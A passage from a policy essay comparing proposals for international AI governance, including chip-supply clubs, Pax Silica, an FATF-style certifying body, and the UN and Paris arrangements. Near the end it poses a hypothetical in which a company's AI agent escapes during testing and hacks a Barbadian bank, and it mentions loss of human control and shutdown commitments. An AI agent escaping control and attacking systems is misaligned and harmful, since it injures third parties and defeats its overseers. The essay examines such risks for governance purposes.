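Members could report chip production, orders, delivery times, stocks and data centre capacity. The "Chip 4", a group that the United States launched in 2022 with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, is a small precedent. The South China Morning Post's *US-led semiconductor alliance setting up 'early warning system' to protect supply chains* reported that, according to Taiwan, the group was setting up a system to alert members to supply disruptions.

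Data collection is the part of the IEA model that would help most with safety. Belfield's registry of chips needs much of the same information, and governments that already collected it to predict shortages could later use it to find large training runs. However, an IEA-style club would receive only national totals from its members, which would not show what any one data centre was doing. It could not check those figures on site, and it would learn nothing about a rival that did not report.

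### A supplier inside the club

The founders of the IEA were oil buyers, and the countries that had cut off their oil were outside the group. The leading member of a club for AI chips would be the United States, the country most able to cut off supplies. American companies design most of the advanced chips, and the US government controls their export. The other members would depend on the United States for chips, so they could hardly use the club to protect themselves from a change in American policy.

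The United States now produces more oil than any other country and remains in the IEA, so a large supplier can belong to a club of consumers. But oil has many sellers, and a member in a dispute with one can buy from another, whereas buyers of the most advanced AI chips have far less choice.

A club that included the main chip producers might come to resemble the exporters' cartel that the IEA's founders feared. In *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply*, Lee (2024) warned that allied control of the whole supply chain could create an "OPEC-style cartel for the digital age". Allies also restrict supplies to one another during disputes. Kumar recalls that in 2019 Japan blocked exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour.

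Even for oil, the IEA's reserves did little to reduce the influence of the major producers, although they made members less vulnerable to extreme disruptions, according to American Affairs.

### Pax Silica

The nearest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to protect supplies of chips, critical minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing. On 15 November 2026 ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

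The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) printed in full, commits the signatories to protect two things:

- **Sensitive technologies** are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, where theft or illicit transfer could give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage, or where misuse could threaten the signatories' security.
- **Critical infrastructure** includes the ports, communications networks, energy systems and digital platforms on which those supply chains depend.

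The declaration uses the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence". According to a footnote, the two terms mean the same thing to some participants.

The signatories also decided to set up working groups, for which the State Department listed five proposed subjects: policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, cooperation on supply chains, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and AI security and resilience. Officials discussed what the groups might deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM.

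Like the IEA, Pax Silica is meant to secure supply, but it has few of the IEA's rules. The declaration requires no reserves, sets no level of shortage at which members must act, and creates no voting system or duty to report data. The working groups could add some of these, but for now a signatory that lost its supply of chips could not demand help from the others. Neither the Netherlands, where ASML is based, nor Taiwan, where TSMC is based, signed the declaration, though TRT Haber's *ABD ve 9 ülke, yapay zekada tedarik zinciri ve altyapı güvenliği için* counts the Netherlands among the participants in Pax Silica.

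The coalition aims to help its members build AI and to keep the technology from others. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* says a central aim is to prevent leaks of sensitive knowledge while creating a stable environment for innovation. When India joined in February 2026, the announcement in News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) presented the partnership as an answer to "restrictive, fear-based regulatory regimes". The group on security and resilience might better protect models from theft, which Belfield also wants. But the declaration sets no compute threshold, requires no tests before a model's release and does not limit what members' companies may train.

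China objected the next day. Sean Tseng of The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly critical of Beijing, reported that the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". The declaration does not name China, but on the day it was signed, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

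*Digital Disintegration*, an essay on the fragmentation of the digital economy, calls such coalitions "techno-blocs", which coordinate control over the main inputs to AI and exclude other countries. A club can secure its own supplies while excluding others, and the IEA has held oil stocks for decades without China as a full member. Exclusion is a much greater weakness in a club meant to restrain AI, because an excluded rival can keep developing whatever the members give up. Pax Silica does not face that problem yet, since its members have given up nothing. They could in principle sell chips only to countries that regulated AI to an agreed standard, but the declaration contains no such condition.

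## The case for a standard-setting body without inspectors

Countries that wanted to sell chips only to well-regulated states would need somebody to decide which states qualified, and a standard-setting body could do that. It would write rules for governments to put into national law and then judge whether they had done so, without inspecting companies' data centres. Supporters think governments would accept this far sooner than inspections, because each would continue to supervise its own companies.

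The fullest design comes from twelve researchers led by Robert Trager of the University of Oxford. Their paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023), proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies, with trade restrictions to back its decisions. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already used the name. It predicted that states would be reluctant to give up authority over AI and suggested that the organisation begin as a forum for debate.

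### What a country would have to do

A country would qualify by adopting the IAIO's rules and showing that its regulator could enforce them. The group left the exact rules open but sketched a licensing system:

- Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. Before training, they would tell the regulator about the data, the method and the chips they planned to use, and they or an outside tester would evaluate the risks.
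- Companies that trained such models would need a separate licence, which would depend on their security and their record of following the rules.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one as well. Their operators could not sell computing time to unlicensed developers. They would have to account for the chips they bought and report customers who were training frontier models.

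Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, national regulators would check data centres and the IAIO would check the regulators, whereas in Belfield's plan an international inspector might eventually check the chips in a data centre. Trager and colleagues prefer to leave inspection to national regulators because an international body that examined the leading developers might leak their technical secrets to rival states. A country that could not afford its own expert regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf.

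The rules would cover only civilian AI, excluding systems that a state builds under its direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. The group reasons that private companies do most frontier development and that military arms control would take longer to agree. A country could therefore hold a certificate while its army trained a model that no outsider had checked.

Certificates would matter because certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips. Penalties of this sort often fail because punishing a rule-breaker also hurts the punisher, so each government waits for the others to act. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a government that kept trading with an uncertified state would put its own certificate at risk.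 They admit that this version would be harder to launch, and that others could abandon it if one large market left.

They also think world trade law would permit the restrictions, since it makes exceptions for safety and national security. A government might still have to show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

### How the FATF turns a list into a penalty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, is the closest precedent for using certification as a penalty. Trager (2026) recounts its history in *Foreign Affairs* (3 December). The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created the FATF in 1989 without a treaty, through a short paragraph in that year's summit declaration that French and American leaders supported. The task force has since grown from 16 members to 40, including every major financial centre, and about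 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

The system works in six steps:

1. FATF members agree on standards, which now consist of 40 recommendations. They can do this quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks.
2. Each government puts the standards into national law and has its regulators supervise the banks.
3. Experts review the country in what the FATF calls a mutual evaluation. They look at its laws and also judge, against 11 "immediate outcomes", whether the system works in practice. They do not search banks for breaches.
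4. The FATF puts countries with weak systems on a grey list or, more seriously, a black list.
5. Member governments require extra checks on transactions that involve a blacklisted country.
6. Banks decide whether business with a listed country is still worth the trouble.

The last step causes most of the harm. The FATF itself does not fine anyone, but a bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars. Many banks therefore find it safer to leave a listed country altogether than to examine each customer there. Costs rise and investment falls in countries on the grey list, while those on the black list lose most of their access to the world's financial system.

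Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. She once chaired the FATF's risk group, so she is judging a system she helped to build. She writes that nuclear weapons began as state programmes at identifiable sites, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world. Like banks, these companies compete across borders, and none can contain the danger alone. She concedes that the FATF is far from perfect but credits it with changing behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification.

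Her plan is more intrusive than Trager's in one respect, because panels of independent experts would assess companies as well as states. She would have the panels judge results rather than compliance with detailed technical rules, which would be obsolete within months.

### Aircraft and ships

Aviation and shipping have similar arrangements. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards. The European Union and China have related policies. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states in much the same way, and ports can turn away or detain ships from a country that fails.

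| Body | What it reviews | Who penalises a failing country | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Laws and supervision against money laundering | Banks, which fear their own regulators | Costly or lost banking services |
| ICAO | Oversight of airlines and airports | Other countries' aviation authorities | Lost air routes |
| IMO | Application of shipping rules | Other countries' ports | Delays, detention or refusal of entry |
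| Proposed AI body | Regulation of AI developers and data centres | Other countries' trade authorities | Lost supplies and markets |

Trager and colleagues point to aviation's safety record. They count 41 accidents worldwide in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. ICAO is responsible for only part of this improvement. Trager and colleagues themselves attribute much of it to national regulators, airlines and airports, and aircraft have also become far better since 1944.

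ICAO also helps states that fail its audits. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, its staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. An AI body would need to do the same, because few governments have people who can evaluate a frontier model.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on border control, because a country can refuse to let an aircraft land, while an AI model can arrive over the internet. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to adapt.

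### Trager's plan of December 2026

In his article, Trager revives the 2023 proposal and argues that governments could set up the body within months. He sees little hope, for now, that the United States and China will sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. A summit or a meeting of ministers could found a standard-setting body without a treaty, as the G7 founded the FATF. ICAO did need a treaty, but 52 governments negotiated it in about a month in 1944.

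The members would then adopt safety standards together. Trager suggests that they could ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept outside monitoring and safety evaluations. They could also require governments to strictly supervise any recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI with little human involvement, and to make sure that people could stop it. The members would revise the standards promptly after new incidents.

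The body could find out whether a country had adopted a standard mostly by reading public documents. Trager gives the example of a rule requiring companies to report AI incidents. Nobody would have to visit California to learn whether the United States had such a rule, because American laws and executive orders are public.

He would also have the body receive data from companies that supply computing power to frontier developers, and leading developers would agree to share information with it directly. If the data showed a large training run in a country whose regulator had licensed none, the body could ask why. The body would still depend on what companies told it, and some developers train their models in their own data centres, so in those cases the supplier and the customer would be the same company.

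### A country that fails

Suppose a country has 200,000 advanced chips in its data centres and has ordered 100,000 more. Its law requires developers to test models before release, but its regulator has no technical staff. A local company releases an untested model that can break into power grids. The following people would have to act under a system built from Trager's proposal and the FATF's practice.

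1. **Reviewers** from other member states compare the law with the regulator's records. They report that the country has adopted the standard but does not apply it.
2. **The body's board** puts the country on a grey list and gives it a year to hire testers and enforce the law. Trade continues, though suppliers and investors know what may follow.
3. **The country's government** does nothing, and after a year the board moves it to the black list.
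4. **Exporting governments** cut off supplies under their own laws. The United States blocks the order for 100,000 chips. The Netherlands refuses to sell lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and Germany does the same with advanced optical equipment. South Korea withholds memory, while Japan and Taiwan withhold materials for making chips.
5. **Cloud companies** in member states stop renting computing power to the country's developers, because their governments order them to.
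6. **Importing governments** bar AI products and services whose supply chains run through the country.
7. **The country's government** hires testers and enforces the law. The reviewers return, and if they are satisfied the board removes the country from the list.

The body's staff and board can produce only a report and a listing. Governments have to impose any penalties, and one large exporter could weaken those penalties by continuing to export as before. Trager and colleagues propose borrowing a rule from existing export-control groups, whose members agree not to make a sale that another member has refused.

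Companies would also have different motives from banks. A bank often gains by leaving a listed country, since a few customers there are not worth the risk of an enormous fine, whereas a chipmaker that gives up an order for 100,000 chips loses the money. Governments could change that by threatening chipmakers and cloud companies with comparable fines, but they would have to pass and enforce those laws.

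The penalties would also be slow. A country that makes no advanced chips would be little affected by the loss of lithography machines. Its 200,000 existing chips would keep working for several years, and the company could continue running its dangerous model on them. The loss of cloud services would have a faster effect, but mainly on developers who relied on foreign data centres. A listing could persuade a government to regulate better in future, but it would be a poor way to stop an emergency.

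### Carney's "technology stability" body

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, supports the Norwegian and Finnish appeal. He has also suggested a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

The name recalls the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a group of the largest economies, set up the FSB after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate financial regulation. It relies on agreement and peer review, and it cannot force a country to adopt a rule. A body that set norms for AI could work the same way. But so far Carney's body resembles the FSB mainly in name and general purpose, which leaves open whether it would review national regulators and what would happen to a country that ignored it.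 If it followed the FSB closely, it would have less power than Trager's, which would use trade to penalise countries that failed to meet its standards.

SCSP, an American think tank, has proposed a more detailed scheme that does cite the FSB. The scheme's members would review one another's regulators, and members that broke the common rules would suffer in the market.

Some proposals use similar terms for a body with a different role. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a "standards body" proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It would be based on Finra, an industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under US government oversight. The body would assess companies rather than governments, testing their AI models up to 30 days before release. Hassabis wants it to cover models from every country but has not explained how an American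 body would make Chinese developers take part.

### Laws that nobody applies

Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. These figures are good evidence that the system gets governments to change their rules, but a country can pass a good law and ignore it. They are much weaker evidence of an effect on crime, and the group concedes that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) notes that some countries apply the FATF's standards more effectively than others, which lets launderers look for the weakest countries.

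AI developers could move to a country with the right laws but a weak regulator. Outsiders can easily check whether a law exists, as Trager says. But to learn whether a regulator applies it well, reviewers would have to judge the regulator's tests, and tests of frontier models are still immature.

The reviewers would also know less than the people they reviewed. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³, but the company's government might keep the discovery secret to protect its lead. Trager and colleagues suggest that the government could recommend the lower threshold without giving its reasons, as states pass intelligence to the IAEA without revealing their sources. They accept that other countries would find an unexplained recommendation less persuasive.

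Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared its inspections to those of a lift company, and said that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not have the same credibility. Trager and colleagues quote him in support of their optional monitoring service, but his remark also counts against the main part of their design, because the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would each be checked by their own regulator.

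### Who would write the rules

The FATF has 40 members, but about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards, so roughly 160 of them have no seat of their own on the body that sets the rules. An AI body could also begin with a few countries that have the expertise and the chips. Trager and colleagues note that a small group could agree faster and share secrets more readily, but warn that countries outside it would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate.

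The proposed board would include countries with and without frontier developers, along with technical experts and civil society. It could reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology, because powerful states might otherwise stay away.

SCSP would give those states much more control. Under its plan, states would have twice as many votes as companies and other non-state members, and each state's share would depend on how many qualifying AI companies it had. If the non-state members held 10 votes, the states would divide 20, and a country with half the qualifying companies would get about 10. This would suit the United States but give a country such as Brazil little reason to accept the rules, apart from the fear of losing access to chips.

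### Whether a listing could hurt the United States or China

Trager thinks the United States and China are both likely to join, particularly if their trading partners do. If enough of those partners traded AI technology only with certified states, the two countries would lose markets and supplies by staying out. They would give up relatively little by joining, since they would keep control of their own regulators and admit no foreign inspectors. Trager and colleagues also argued in 2023 that the major powers share an interest in preventing a global catastrophe and in keeping dangerous AI away from smaller groups.

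Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could make a listing very harmful to the United States, but they would be very unlikely to do so. American chip companies depend on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and South Korean memory, and American developers would soon run short of chips if all three governments cut off supplies. But those governments rely on American chip designs and, in varying degrees, on American military protection. The FATF's example gives little reason to expect a listing to work against the United States, because banks obey the FATF's lists partly for fear of losing access to dollars. The United States controls that access and would be very unlikely to use it against itself.

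Buyers might have more influence than suppliers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union should jointly limit access to their markets to AI companies that accept independent audits and tests before release. American companies that refused would lose revenue, and nobody would have to cut off an ally's chips. However, the buyers' own businesses would lose the best models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* concludes that such countries can draft standards and lend them legitimacy but cannot enforce a pause.

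China is more exposed to a loss of supplies, but American export controls have already cut off some of them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. Complete separation might therefore double the gap. A listing would achieve only part of that, because Chinese developers also learn from published research and obtain some smuggled American chips. Importers also could not easily keep Chinese models out, since many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

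Another reason for both powers to join is to influence the rules. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country that sets standards can protect its technological lead and its companies' position abroad. They urge Washington to overcome its wariness of multilateral forums so that Beijing does not shape the rules alone. The motive is plausible, but two rivals that joined for this reason might spend years blocking each other's standards.

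Trager hopes that smaller countries can draw in the two strongest, but the FATF also developed in the opposite order. The United States backed the task force from the beginning, and other countries then had to deal with a system that already had the dollar behind it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China will agree to limits that leave it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a deal.

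A reward might work better than a threat, but the 2023 design offers China only a small one. China would need certification to buy advanced chips from members, but a government could still refuse to sell for other reasons. Even if China adopted every standard and passed every review, it could remain under American export controls. The United States would probably have to promise to relax some of those controls to make certification worthwhile for China.

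## The case for many overlapping arrangements

A standard-setting body could do little unless the United States, China or most of their trading partners joined it. Some scholars doubt that governments will agree on any single body for AI, and think governments could manage without one. These scholars expect a regime complex, with several institutions and none in charge.

Governments already deal with climate change through many overlapping institutions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists them, including the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the Green Climate Fund, the development banks, a coalition of cities and the IEA. Less than a year after OpenAI's leaders called for an agency like the IAEA, the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for a single institution had faded,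 because the problems, companies and governments involved were too varied for one body and relations between the major powers were too poor.

Supporters of this view predict that governments will create many partial arrangements and no central agency. They also believe this patchwork would govern AI better than an agency could. The prediction may be right even if they are wrong about that, since governments often settle for whatever they can agree on.

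### Why one agency is unlikely

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, divide the obstacles into "first-order" and "second-order" cooperation problems. First-order problems arise because no government sits above states, so no state can be sure that the others will keep a promise. AI makes this worse because states expect it to bring economic and military advantages. In 2023, for example, a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council that American controls on chip exports undermined the prospects for cooperation on AI.

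Second-order problems come from the international institutions themselves, which have far more member states than they did in the 1940s, handle more complicated subjects and adapt slowly. Governments have often responded to a new problem by creating a new body whose responsibilities overlap with those of existing ones. The same governments, with the same habits, would have to negotiate the creation of an AI agency.

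Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike in fields such as health, the ability to develop and regulate AI is so concentrated that a deal between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. But in early 2024 the three wanted different things. The EU was writing new laws, the United States preferred to leave companies alone, and China combined industry self-discipline with rules for particular uses.

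Conditions were also more favourable when governments founded the IAEA in 1957. They were creating many international institutions at the time, and they broadly agreed that nuclear weapons threatened humanity's existence. Roberts and colleagues find no such agreement about AI.

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington describes an October 2023 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The resolution was not binding and mainly stressed the need to understand and address the problem, but five countries voted against it, including India and Russia, and eight abstained, including China, Israel and Turkey. Nabil infers that governments would find it much harder to agree on the vaguer risks that a general AI agency would have to handle.

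Governments have since become more worried. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The increase weakens the claim that states do not see a common danger, but it is much weaker evidence that they agree on a remedy.

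### Why several bodies might be better

The Carnegie Endowment gives three reasons for thinking a regime complex suits AI. First, different institutions can work on different problems at once, such as assessing the science, widening access to the technology and limiting its military use. Second, each institution can choose its own members. A body that compares scientific evidence may want every country to join, one that sets demanding safety rules may work only among a few states with similar aims, and another may need companies as full members. Third, governments can begin with declarations and voluntary codes, which they can revise as the technology changes, instead of waiting years for a treaty.

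Nabil compares autonomous weapons, which are an arms control problem, with facial recognition, a human rights problem, and the shortage of AI skills in poor countries, an economic development problem. He sees little reason to give all three to the same officials. He proposes that existing UN agencies build up their own expertise, write voluntary frameworks and advise governments that cannot afford specialists. New UN bodies might follow if particular problems required them.

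Roberts and colleagues judge the options by whether they help states coordinate for mutual benefit and whether they make decisions democratically. They think an "IAEA for AI" would fail the first test. A central body's mandate tends to be hard to adapt, which is a serious weakness when the technology changes so fast. They also argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material and affects so many sectors that a central regulator would need unprecedented powers.

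On the second test, Roberts and colleagues concede that a UN agency would have a strong democratic mandate, because member states would have delegated authority to it. Few bodies in a regime complex would have such a mandate, but scientists, companies and campaign groups could take part more directly if they had the resources to attend so many meetings. Roberts and colleagues also warn that AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to try to capture a central agency. Smaller bodies are just as vulnerable. Their example is the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded with academics and civil society groups. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, left it in 2020 after concluding that it had not changed its corporate members' attitudes.

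Much of this case applies only to an agency that covers every use of AI, and the most detailed proposals are narrower. OpenAI's leaders wanted an agency only for superintelligence, and Belfield's would cover very large training runs at five to ten companies. Neither would have to settle disputes about facial recognition. Nabil accepts that agreement may be easier in narrow and well-defined areas. The objection about bottlenecks applies to a narrow agency too, but it greatly understates how concentrated the chip supply chain is.

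Roberts and colleagues conclude that strengthening existing bodies is "more desirable and realistic" than creating a central one. They give strong evidence that it is more realistic. But their evidence that it is more desirable depends partly on the same facts, because they assess each option under present political conditions, in which an agency would be hard to establish at all. They do not show that an agency with the support of the major powers would do worse than strengthened existing bodies.

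A regime complex could also include an inspecting agency. Governments control nuclear technology, for example, through the NPT, the IAEA, the Security Council and several groups of exporting states. The IAEA has inspectors but no authority over the others. For AI, it matters more whether any part of the regime complex will be able to check what companies and governments do.

### What governments have built

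The UN's advisory body on AI, which Guterres appointed in 2023, recommended a collection of smaller institutions in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a network and a fund to build expertise, a framework for data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The report discussed an international agency under a heading that ended in a question mark. The Strategist's *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration* argued for a small office that would report to the secretary-general and connect the work of the other institutions.

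Governments have since created several of these.

By February 2026 the General Assembly had confirmed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Free Malaysia Today reported. The panel published its first assessment in July. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment, and the Carnegie Endowment had warned that an AI report produced at that speed would be out of date when it appeared. Guterres summed up the panel's finding as "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities", according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, the panel also judged that the Hugging Face breach had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. Roberts and colleagues had thought a UN expert body desirable but wrongly doubted that governments would create one, and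 suggested the OECD as a stopgap. The panel can advise, but it cannot make a company show it anything.

The UN held the first of its policy dialogues in Geneva the same month. Guterres said 111 of the countries there had never before taken part in a discussion of AI. The UN has scheduled the second dialogue for May 2027 in New York.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments promised to encourage cooperation between their AI safety institutes, in a declaration that the UK government published. The resulting network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, mainly helps make tests comparable. If British and Japanese testers put different questions to the same model, they may reach different conclusions about its danger, and neither government can tell whether the difference comes from the model or the method. Shared methods would remove some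 of that doubt, but testers would still need the developer's consent to access a model.

In February 2026, 86 countries signed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of global meetings on AI. India delayed its release by a day to collect more signatures. The text supports "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and lists voluntary initiatives, but contains no concrete commitment to regulate. A year earlier, 61 countries, including China, had accepted the statement of the previous summit, in Paris, but the United States and Britain had refused to sign it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. The day before the New Delhi declaration came out, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still signed the declaration, evidently seeing no conflict between it and that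 position.

**The Paris Declaration.** President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. The text they produced is much more specific than the one from New Delhi. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI are not among them. The signatories made three commitments:

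1. They will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
2. Everyone involved in AI will answer for their own part in it. Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and will maintain ways to shut models down, even during training. Governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
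3. Governments, researchers and developers will share information about serious incidents and set up early warning systems. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

Several of these promises have large exceptions. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text does not specify who decides when that is. They must be able to shut down only the models they control, which would exclude copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. The declaration mentions verification but gives nobody the right to carry it out. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement set no timetable or sanctions.

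The list of signatories has changed quickly. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) gives Canada's first list as six governments, ten companies, the tenth being the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and four research and campaign organisations. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, joined the meeting, but the United States was not among the governments that signed that day.

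The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers had not planned to negotiate an agreement. In their Bridgetown Call to Action, they asked governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI skills and equipment in poorer countries. Participants suggested that neighbouring countries could share pools of AI chips. Guterres has proposed a fund to build expertise, with a first target of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* points out that the text names no donors.

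Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres also asked UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply these measures alone. Gill described it as something countries could use to build their own systems, rather than a treaty or regulation. He told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that international cooperation should make national approaches more compatible "without imposing a single model". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to finish the work.

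| Arrangement | Members | United States and China | Legal force | Inspection | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Governments are not members | Advice only | None | None |
| Testing network | National testing institutes | Unclear | Voluntary cooperation | No powers of its own | None |
| New Delhi declaration | 86 countries | Both signed | Not binding | None | None |
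| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies at first, with more since | Neither was among the first nine governments | Political commitments | None, though developers promise some support for outside evaluators | None |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | Issued by the UN and Barbados | No known commitment from either | Political appeal | None | None |

The forecast of early 2024 has therefore held up well. In under three years, governments have set up at least five arrangements but no agency. The table leaves out others, such as Pax Silica, China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the voluntary accord that heads of American companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

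The Norwegian and Finnish appeal, however, revived interest in a single institution, which the Carnegie Endowment thought had faded. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the appeal. Many governments evidently consider the patchwork insufficient, though they have not yet replaced it.

### Gaps, duplication and easy promises

The Carnegie Endowment itself names the main drawbacks of a regime complex. With nobody in charge, institutions can duplicate each other's work and still leave important jobs undone, and it becomes hard to hold any one government responsible. A dissatisfied country can also turn to a friendlier institution or set up a rival one, a practice known as forum shopping. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement between the major powers has split the work of setting rules there into competing efforts.

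The calendar for 2027 already shows duplication. Governments plan another global AI summit in Geneva, the second UN dialogue in New York and, if Britain follows through on its plans, prominent discussions of AI at the G20. They are also supposed to complete Guterres's framework by November. The Paris signatories are working on their own framework, which covers testing, transparency and incident reports, as his would. Large foreign ministries can send people to all of these meetings, but small ones and campaign groups will have to choose.

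The gaps are easier to see in a particular case. At Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked whether an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She said that it should. Suppose the agent had escaped during a test at an American company:

- If the company had signed the Paris Declaration, it would have promised to share information about serious incidents, but the text does not say whom it must tell or how soon. Barbados was not one of the nine original signatories.
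- The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it connects only those two governments.
- The testing network could help its members design a test for the fault, and the UN panel could describe the breach in its next assessment. Neither could make the company hand over its records.
- Guterres's framework is meant to include cross-border reports of serious incidents, but governments have not written it yet.

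Barbados might therefore first hear of the breach from the bank. Many poor countries would also have nobody to act on a warning. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents and low-income countries have six.

Companies can also choose between forums. Roberts and colleagues count four organisations that write technical standards for AI: the International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the International Telecommunication Union. A company that finds one standard too demanding can choose another that suits it better and still claim to follow an international standard.

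Broad agreement may also conceal disagreement. All G20 members have endorsed fairness in AI. Roberts and colleagues observe that the EU applied this principle by moving to ban facial recognition, while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognise a person's ethnicity. After the New Delhi summit, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, dismissed the declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the American signature as a sign that the AI industry approved of the declaration.

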